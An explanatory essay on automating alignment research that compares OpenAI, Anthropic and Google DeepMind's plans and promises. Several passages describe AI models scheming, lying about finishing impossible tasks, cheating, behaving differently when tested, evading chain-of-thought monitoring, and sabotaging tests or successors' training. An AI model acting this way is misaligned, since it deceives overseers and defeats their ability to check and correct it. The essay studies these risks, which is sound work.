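# Automating alignment research: a feasible plan, or mainly public relations for AI developers?

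## What automating alignment research means

Automating alignment research means using AI systems to do the research that is supposed to keep AI systems safe. Alignment here means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement, lists automated alignment research among the team's current topics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives help with alignment as one reason for building an automated AI researcher. Both are developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models. Critics suspect that developers use the plan mainly to reassure people while they continue building AI.

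The case for automation starts from a shortage of people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a magazine article of April 2026, reports that roughly 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. AI labour is far more plentiful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic alone had about 30,000 AI agents (systems that independently carry out long computer tasks) doing research and engineering at any one time. Most were not working on alignment specifically, but the figure gives an idea of how much AI labour is available.

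### What alignment researchers do

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how capable it is or whether its task is ethical. An aligned model may fail because it lacks the ability, or, as Transformer points out, may faithfully run a phishing campaign for a criminal who asks for one. The words "when no one is checking" matter because models are getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them, as Pistillo and colleagues note. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

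Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model will lie about having finished a task that it could not finish. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI result in which GPT-5.5 did this in 29 per cent of samples on impossible coding tasks. The researcher writes a few hundred impossible tasks, decides what will count as a lie, and runs the model on them. Some of the supposed lies in the transcripts turn out to be honest mistakes, so the researcher tightens the scoring. The researcher then trains a copy of the model on examples of admitting failure and tests it again, and finds that the rate of lying has halved. The researcher still has to work out whether the model has become more honest or has learnt to spot this kind of task and, if it is more honest here, what that implies for a stronger model whose work nobody can follow. Designing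 and running the tests is empirical alignment research. Working out what to measure and what the results imply, where experiments alone cannot decide, is conceptual alignment research.

That week is invented, but it resembles the routine that Ethan Perez recommended to newcomers in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), before agents wrote most of the code. Perez told them to keep each experiment under about 16 hours, so that they could run it overnight, read the results in the morning, then choose and build the next experiment during the day. A weekly meeting with a supervisor kept the project on course. When judging potential collaborators, he gave roughly 70 per cent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, 20 per cent to driving the project's direction, and the rest to communication and teamwork. Only half of that 20 per cent was for the high-level question of what is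 worth studying.

AI systems have most quickly taken on the part of the work to which Perez gives a large weight. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reported that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing almost all the team's research code, running standard tests and training jobs mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. Leike adds that decisions of research taste take up only a very small fraction of the team's time. That matches Perez's weights, but the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance. The Friday question in the example might take an hour and determine whether the rest of the week's work was worth anything. Judgement is also part of tasks that look mechanical. Bowkis and colleagues observe that searching a model for bad behaviour involves choices about which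 behaviours to look for, how to build the test setting and how to interpret what the model did.

OpenAI's figures for its own research organisation, which cover AI research in general, are consistent with this. The company sorted its coding agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. A human had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

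### Degrees of automation

"Automation" can therefore mean anything from a better code editor to a laboratory without people. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton drew the most useful distinctions in *Automation collapse* (2024). They treat the goal as finding a procedure that takes in data and puts out a safe, highly capable AI system, and they ask who invents the procedure and how people check it:

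1. People write the overall procedure, and AI systems fill in details. A language model might, for instance, write explanations of the thousands of internal features of another model.
2. An AI system invents the procedure, and people judge it by experimental results on the models that it produces.
3. An AI system invents the procedure, and people check the procedure itself, reading the reasoning and the design of the experiments as well as the results.
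4. People trust the AI system to know when it is right, and do not check.

The authors set the last level aside, since it calls for more capable systems than such plans would start with. Their main claim is that level 2 offers less than it seems to. Suppose an agent tries out hundreds of training methods and people accept whichever one yields models that pass a set of safety tests. To trust the result, people need a reason to think the tests would have caught an unsafe model, and that reason has to cover the agent, the tools and models it may use, and the tests themselves. But anyone who has such a reason has in effect written a safety procedure and let an AI fill in the details, which is level 1. The plan may still be a good one, and much faster than working by hand, but it deserves the same scrutiny as a human-written plan, and people should write down the argument for its safety before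 the agents start. The alternative is to read and judge the AI's own arguments, which human reviewers may find very hard. One reader replied that level 3 might reduce to level 1 in the same way, because people also need a reason to think that the arguments they accept are likely to be true. The objection seems right, though a reviewer who can follow an argument can at least check something besides a score.

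Transformer placed existing tools at level 1 in April 2026. In the same month, an Anthropic project went further on one narrow problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents a research problem and a score to raise, and left them to propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. They called each agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) described AARs that repeatedly search the literature, propose a training method and try it on a model, to reduce one known fault at a time. Both projects look like level 2, because people chose the problem and the measure, agents invented the methods, and the methods were selected by their measured results. Anthropic's own summary of the April work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), warns that the result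 does not indicate that models are now general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

Pistillo and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research instead ask which of three functions AI agents have taken over: doing the work, reviewing it, or deciding what to do and what to release. Their evidence covers all AI research and development inside the companies, most of which is not about alignment.

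| Function | Position in 2026, as Pistillo and colleagues report it |
|---|---|
| Doing the work | At Anthropic, AI does at least large chunks of the task, under close human direction, in more than 90 per cent of the work |
| Reviewing the work | Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform; people read about 50 |
| Deciding | People still set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions |

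The boundary of the last row is moving. AI "led" under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, where leading means finishing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve. Leading a task is still far from choosing a research programme.

### Bootstrapping from one generation to the next

The plan is to use each generation of AI to help align the next, stronger one, an approach called bootstrapping. Nobody expects today's agents to work out how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give the most precise account of bootstrapping.

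Call the current system Agent N. Many copies of it, together with human researchers, develop and test ways of aligning its successor, Agent N+1. From all the evidence they draw up an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement of how likely it is that the next model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues define theirs more narrowly, as a probability:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

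Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming is high enough, the developer deploys it, and it joins the workforce and helps to assess Agent N+2. From then on, each assessment must also include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to get the next assessment right.

People do less of the work as automation advances. Early on, they set the targets and decide whether encouraging experimental results are enough to show that a system is safe. Later, AI agents invent new metrics and lines of research and begin to write the safety assessments themselves, while people act more like a funding body, reading reports and allocating resources.

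The plan depends on two conditions. The first agent must not be scheming, since later agents cannot be relied on to correct a saboteur at the start of the chain. Each step up in capability must also be small enough that Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. Even then, small risks add up. If each of ten successive assessments has a 98 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain is about 18 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and later agents with better methods might make later assessments more reliable. But Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor, or sabotages the tests, and so passes the fault on to a more capable system.

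### The alignment MVP

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, borrowed a business term and proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" (MVP), a system aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of more capable systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the target more precise in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which defines an alignment MVP as AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

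Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is a better target than an aligned superintelligence. Building the MVP is no harder, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research itself. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP, which would then help them with the remaining work. People might also be able to build an MVP but never be able to align a superintelligence directly, in which case they would need the MVP first. If both approaches would work, starting with the MVP is probably faster, since AIs can do research quickly and a developer can run many copies of them.

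Leike's later essay adds the practical reason that human alignment researchers can understand a human-level automated researcher's work, because it is in their own field, but may not understand a superintelligence's work at all. Leike infers that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

The argument's weak point is its "if" clause. Carlsmith accepts that no amount of research at the level of top human experts may be enough, or that it may be enough in principle but come too late. The plan also has a circularity to resolve, because an MVP is by definition safe. Transformer reports Carlsmith as saying that AI capable and empowered enough to help much would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so developers would already need a good deal of alignment to use it. Defenders of the plan have to reply that a moderate amount of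 alignment is enough to begin with. That is plausible for agents working on a narrow problem inside a sealed computing environment, but much less plausible for agents that run a research programme.

People can still oversee the research once an MVP exists. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Even a significantly superhuman AI researcher could in principle work under human supervision, with people reading its output as it is produced and stepping in only when they see a problem.

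### Three separate questions

Arguments about automating alignment research often treat three questions as one: whether the plan would work if a developer seriously tried it, whether developers will seriously try it, and whether they state it mainly for its effect on the public. Answering one does not settle the others.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer could fail at automating alignment research without noticing, even if it is sincere, funds the work generously and uses agents that are not scheming. Hundreds of experiments might all suggest that a model is safe while relying on the same assumption, such as that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour once a model has real power. If that assumption is false, the results would all be misleading, and the developer could release a dangerous model believing it to be safe.

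A company's press office might adopt the plan to calm legislators while its managers never give it a budget. The company's statement would be for show, but the method could still be sound. Wen and colleagues have published their code and data, so a rival company or a government institute could use them regardless of why Anthropic wanted the work done.

Sincerity and effort don't always go together either. The head of a safety team may believe in the plan while the company gives the computing power to its next product. Carlsmith writes that even a developer with an alignment MVP could fail by giving the work too little money, staff, computing power and leadership attention, and also lists "misuse of the meme" as a worry. Critics' first example is usually OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out in 2023 to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and later collapsed. A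 company might also talk about alignment purely to please customers and still do the research, because businesses pay for models that tell them the truth. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, described that demand to Transformer.

The answers affect one another. A plan that gets no computing power is less likely to work, and a developer that privately thought the plan hopeless would have little reason to announce it except as public relations. But the evidence for each answer is different. Experiments provide evidence about whether agents can do the research, while budgets and staffing provide evidence about whether a developer is trying. Motive is the hardest to establish, because promising to automate alignment research is easy, whether or not the developer means it.

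## What developers have promised and what they have delivered

Outsiders can check a promise that names a budget, a date or a result. OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to alignment and set itself a four-year deadline. People close to the project say it never received that computing power. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, then dropped the promise in February 2026. Google DeepMind has promised much less, and Rohin Shah, one of its senior safety researchers, denies that its plan is to have AI do the alignment research.

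### OpenAI's plan of 2022

OpenAI published its plan to automate alignment research in 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. In *Our approach to alignment research*, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that OpenAI would train models on people's ratings of their answers, train other models to help people rate answers that are hard to judge, and eventually train models to do alignment research. They thought it would be very difficult to find a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes, so they aimed for a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the AI's research, and AI would eventually do almost all of the intellectual work.

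The plan relies on two assumptions. One is that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. The other is that a system with human-level ability in only the relevant fields would be easier to align than a more general or more capable one.

OpenAI reported measured results for the first two lines of work. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained on human ratings, to those of a model 100 times its size, and the extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the initial training of GPT-3. People who read a model's criticisms of a summary found 50 per cent more flaws in it. OpenAI had no comparable results for the third line, automated alignment research. It wrote that existing models were not yet capable enough, and that it did not know when later ones would be.

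The 2022 document is more a research agenda than a promise. It has no budget, no date and no test of whether the third line of work has succeeded. OpenAI made one definite commitment, which was to give outside alignment researchers access to a useful model once it had one. It has arguably kept that commitment, since anyone can now pay to use far more capable models. OpenAI acknowledged that AI help with evaluation could amplify small biases in the helper. More seriously, it warned that the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems. OpenAI did not explain what it would do in that case.

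### Superalignment and the 20 per cent

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027.

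Under the announced plan, the team would first develop a way to train models on tasks that people cannot judge well. It would use AI systems to help judge those tasks, and study how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. The team would then check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods detected them.

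OpenAI was vaguer about how anyone would know that the team had succeeded. In a footnote, it said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This standard was demanding because much of that community doubted the plan, but OpenAI named no panel or procedure for deciding whether the team had met it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, asked Leike on social media how the team would notice that it was failing. In a reply reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Leike said the team would measure progress on separate parts of its research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology moved.

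thezvi objected that GPT-5 was a bad yardstick. The reason for having the project at all was that methods which work on current models may fail on much more capable ones, so a well-behaved GPT-5 would not show that the team was on course. The objection is a good one, although Leike had claimed only that GPT-5 would be an indicator. thezvi also wanted to know what OpenAI would do if it reached the deadline knowing that it had no solution. OpenAI had written only that it hoped its findings would let it and others "plan appropriately". Nothing in the announcement committed the company to hold back a model.

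OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute attracted the most attention. Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then. But the 20 per cent applied only to compute OpenAI had "secured to date", and OpenAI gave no schedule for providing it "over the next four years".

These details make a large difference. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its stock every year. If it gives the team 20 units a year, the team's share falls from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth. If 20 units have to last all four years, the share starts at 5 per cent and ends at about 0.6 per cent. The company could also give the team almost nothing for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The promise could be read in any of these three ways.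 The journalist Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team which one applied.

Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, just after the team ended, and drew on about six sources who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the kind of problem Anthropic gave its automated researchers in April 2026. One source said the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

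The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, a boardroom fight caused much of the trouble, and a team with a stronger supporter might have fared better. But OpenAI was giving the project low priority within months of announcing it, while Sutskever was still there to defend it, if the other source is right.

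All of these people spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing shares in OpenAI under agreements that forbade criticism of the company. OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike, however, made part of the main claim publicly under his own name.

### Why Leike left, and how OpenAI replied

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it. Roughly 25 remaining members moved to other work inside the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and was finding it harder and harder to get its research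 done.

These are complaints about the company's priorities. Leike did not write that the method had failed, and his team at Anthropic now relies heavily on AI agents. The end of Superalignment is good evidence of how OpenAI treated the plan, but not of whether the plan can work, because the team never had the resources to test it fairly.

In a conciliatory first reply, quoted by the Milwaukee Independent, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer statement that emphasized rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work for future ones. According to Business Insider, Brockman wrote that OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its safety standard for more capable models and would accept later releases as a result. Neither passage addresses the compute. In a safety update published on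 the day of Kahn's article, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its safety work had always happened across the company.

OpenAI soon used the same point to defend the pledge. In July 2024 members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to ask whether the company would honour its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on AI safety research. The senators had left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound much bigger than it was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the commitment. He described it as at least 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023, to be used over several years, and wrote that OpenAI had always intended it for safety work across the company and not for one team.

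Kwon's account is partly right. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was never meant only for the Superalignment team. But OpenAI assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. If compute spent on making ChatGPT safer counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could meet its pledge with work it would have had to do anyway to sell the product.

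OpenAI may not have broken the literal terms of its pledge. It has until July 2027 to use the compute, and one fifth of what it owned in mid-2023 is probably a small part of what it owns now. Kwon did not tell the senators how much of the compute OpenAI had used or what it had used it for. But OpenAI clearly gave the team it had set up for this work far less support than its announcement had led people to expect.

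Some critics also cite the closure of OpenAI's mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other jobs and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Despite the team's name, OpenAI had created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not to automate alignment research. Closing it may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it is almost no evidence about the company's commitment to automating that research.

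### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's most detailed recent statement is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September by Sutskever's successor as chief scientist. Pachocki expects AI systems to play a growing part in building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved. The automated research would have to produce new alignment methods, and with them a structured argument, called a safety case, that each more capable system is safe enough.

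The goal has shifted since 2023. The Superalignment team set out to build an automated *alignment* researcher, whereas Pachocki's automated researcher works on AI in general, with alignment as one of its uses. He argues for joining the two because useful alignment methods have usually grown out of progress in AI. Training on human ratings was essential to the first AI assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only once models reasoned in writing. These examples are fair, but the more closely the two kinds of research mix, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI is putting its effort into alignment or into capability research, which makes AI systems more able. OpenAI met its goal of building an automated research intern on schedule, but that was a capability goal.

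Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has not made this a priority, because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. He names the two together, so it is unclear how much of OpenAI's effort goes to alignment. The progress figures that OpenAI published alongside the essay do not show this either. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, but the count covers all of OpenAI's research.

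The essay is unusually pessimistic for a company publication. OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The company avoids grading this text in training so that models have no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at controlling what they write, and they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. He calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the model before it, but warns that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in general ability.

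He concludes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up training compute at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

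That is more than OpenAI offered in its 2022 plan or its Superalignment announcement, neither of which mentioned stopping. But it is very hard to hold the company to this, because Pachocki does not define "as needed", name a test result that would trigger a slowdown, or give anyone outside OpenAI a part in the decision. He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that greatly speeding up such research is right for the field as a whole. Wanting to stay at the frontier gives OpenAI a strong reason to conclude that a slowdown is not needed yet.

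### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has gone furthest in practice, with the two 2026 projects in which its agents did alignment research. Its formal policy covers narrower tasks. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February. Among the goals it listed was a largely automated method of attacking its own safeguards, which would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Another goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development at the company and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems.

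Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also defines the point at which AI research is automated enough to need much stronger precautions. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if effective computing power, which counts both more compute and better algorithms, normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

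At that point, the policy says, AI systems may be doing much of the research used to judge their own safety, and they may be able to manipulate the evidence. This risk is close to the central worry about automating alignment research. The policy calls for very high standards of proof in response, but the passage is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company writes that it cannot commit to following on its own.

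The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed this commitment, which was the fallback if safety research, automated or not, failed to keep up.

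Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.
- Governments moved more slowly than it had hoped, and the political climate turned against regulation.
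- Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company. A report by the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Version 3.4 adds the argument that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

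The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others, and a developer that falls behind has fewer frontier models to study. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if all of them accept it, none will ever stop alone. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. By its own account, it knew in 2023 that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's later requirements, and it hoped that governments would have stepped in by then.

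People dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and some conclude that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. In its defence, Anthropic kept the part of the promise that had already taken effect, putting the third level of safeguards in place for the relevant models in May 2025. It also announced the change openly, with reasons, before reaching the higher levels, rather than quietly defining those levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It seems fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it. The difference is small for anyone who had relied on the pause, though, because Anthropic cancelled the commitment before it could become burdensome.

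The replacement is a set of goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. The company will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. It has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. These changes should give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but less assurance that the company would stop.

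The risk reports are also supposed to cover any gaps between Anthropic's precautions and those it recommends for the whole industry, and to explain whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic writes the reports candidly, critics will be able to use them to show where it falls short.

### Google DeepMind and the "homework" plan

Shah denies that Google DeepMind's safety plan is to have AI do its "alignment homework", which critics often claim is every AI company's plan. The company's 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety runs to more than 100 pages, and Shah points out that its section on misalignment hardly mentions AI-driven alignment research, if at all. That section describes two lines of defence. Developers try to align the model through better training and methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. They also monitor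 the model and restrict what it can access, in case alignment fails.

Automated research does appear earlier in the paper, among the background assumptions. The authors expect that if AI greatly speeds up capability research, it could speed up safety research to match. Shah does not think such an assumption amounts to a plan. He compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. A manager tries to hire the most competent people and avoid those whose work only looks good, but nobody would call "hire people and have them do the work" a safety plan.

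One critic extended the comparison to a new hire who arrives as ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as anyone else, with some put in charge of recruitment. If they are bad hires, they will recruit more like themselves, and a single mistake could change the whole organisation. The critic added that current models sometimes claim to have finished work they have not, cheat on assignments, and know when someone is testing them. Shah replied that human employees also bluff their managers and prepare for interviews, and that organisations cope with this imperfectly. He said developers have more ways to correct an AI than employers have to correct a person, and that he would be far more optimistic if these were the only problems. He agreed that the evidence so far should not reassure anyone much about scheming, because today's systems are not yet capable enough for their behaviour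 to reveal much.

Another critic asked what the company would do about superintelligence, since the paper leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. Shah answered that the phrase refers to risks other than misalignment, and that the two lines of defence could extend to superintelligence. He does not think it makes sense to have the kind of plan his critics want. He said his own approach, not necessarily the company's, is to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. The critic found this too vague for such an important project, and suspected it meant working things out along the way with the help of automated alignment research.

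Shah is right on the narrow question of what Google DeepMind intends, since nothing in his account suggests that it plans to leave alignment to AI. The background assumption still matters, because if AI sped up capability research and safety research did not keep pace, the company would have less time to carry out the rest of its approach. Google DeepMind has no record of breaking promises on automated alignment, mainly because it has made no specific ones.

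Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a statement in 2026 asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is consistent with Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's argument about competition, but it doesn't commit any of the companies to slowing down in the meantime.

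### The statements compared

No developer has yet published a statement that combines specific alignment tasks, a budget, a deadline, a measure of success and a condition for stopping. Superalignment came closest, lacking only a condition for stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since moved towards promises that are harder to break. OpenAI replaced a stated share of compute and a four-year target with a promise to do what is needed, and Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with goals that it grades itself. In the table, "kept" means kept as of December 2026.

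| Statement | Tasks | Resources | Date | Measure of success | Condition for stopping | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research plan, 2022 | Three lines of research | None stated | None | None for automated research | None | Too vague to judge, though outside researchers did get access to capable models |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023 | Train, check and stress-test an automated alignment researcher | 20 per cent of compute secured by July 2023, over four years | July 2027 | Evidence that convinces the research community | None | Team closed after ten months, far short of 20 per cent; in 2024 OpenAI maintained that the pledge stood across the company |
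| Pachocki, 2026 | Automated research on alignment and monitoring; safety cases | None stated | None | None | Withhold scaling "as needed", with no threshold | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic, first scaling policy, 2023 | Safeguards for each capability level, with later levels largely undefined | None stated | Set by capability, not by calendar | Safeguards ready before the next level | Pause development | Third-level safeguards delivered; pause withdrawn in February 2026 |
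| Anthropic, current scaling policy, 2026 | Goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy | No amounts | Risk reports every three to six months | Self-grading, with some outside review | No unilateral pause; some commitments depend on competitors | Too early to judge |
| Google DeepMind, technical approach, 2025 | Aligned training, oversight, monitoring and access control | None stated for automated alignment | None for automated alignment | None for automated alignment | None for automated alignment | No specific promise to keep |

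## The argument that the goal is mainly public relations

Critics who call automated alignment research public relations rarely accuse anyone of lying. Lermen (2025), in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, writes only that the plan's main impact "may very well be" to give the people who advance AI capabilities "a story to tell to worried people". (Lermen uses "superalignment" for any plan to have AI align stronger AI, not just for the work of OpenAI's former team.) Other critics have added to the charge, and the whole argument runs roughly like this:

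1. Developers gain from saying that AI will help solve alignment, because it calms people who might otherwise try to stop them.
2. Saying so costs them almost nothing, whether or not they mean it.
3. Their plans are too vague for anyone to show what is wrong with them.
4. When they have made definite promises, their conduct has fallen short.
5. Therefore the goal serves mainly to reassure.

"Serves" can mean two things here. Developers might intend the goal to reassure people, and would then drop it if nobody were worried. Or reassurance might be the goal's main effect, whatever anyone intends. Lermen's sentence is about the effect. Sincere reassurance can still do harm, as when a doctor who believes that a cure is coming leads a patient to put off an operation.

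### What developers gain from the promise

In September, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) discussed what the two companies had to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the usual cynical answers: that the warnings advertise the products' power, distract from harms such as plagiarism and water use, and encourage governments to restrict AI to a few well-connected companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

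This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that the promise to automate alignment research is. People can sincerely fear a danger and still offer the public a remedy they only half believe in. The warning gives legislators a reason to stop AI development, but if they also believe the promise, they have a reason to allow it.

Alexander's tests can also be applied to the promise, up to a point. The idea of automating alignment research is older than the companies' need for it. Carlsmith notes that early writers on the subject usually imagined a "seed AI", a modest system that would improve itself while preserving its own alignment, which was a form of automated alignment research.

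The idea also has supporters who do not speak for a developer. The philosopher Will MacAskill defended it in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the passage Lermen quotes, MacAskill complains that the book's argument skips the period in which people could use "potentially vast quantities of AI labour" to help align the next generation of models. He expects such a period because he now thinks sudden, large leaps in intelligence are unlikely. He still puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 per cent and wants society to be able to slow development down.

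Lermen answers that gradual progress is not enough. During that period, AI systems would have to be good at alignment research, people would need clear goals and checkable measures to give them, and the problem would have to be one that this kind of work can solve. The plan would also require that nobody else build a dangerous system first. Lermen adds that even MacAskill's slow version might last only months. These are serious objections to the plan's chances of success, but they would apply equally if every developer were completely sincere.

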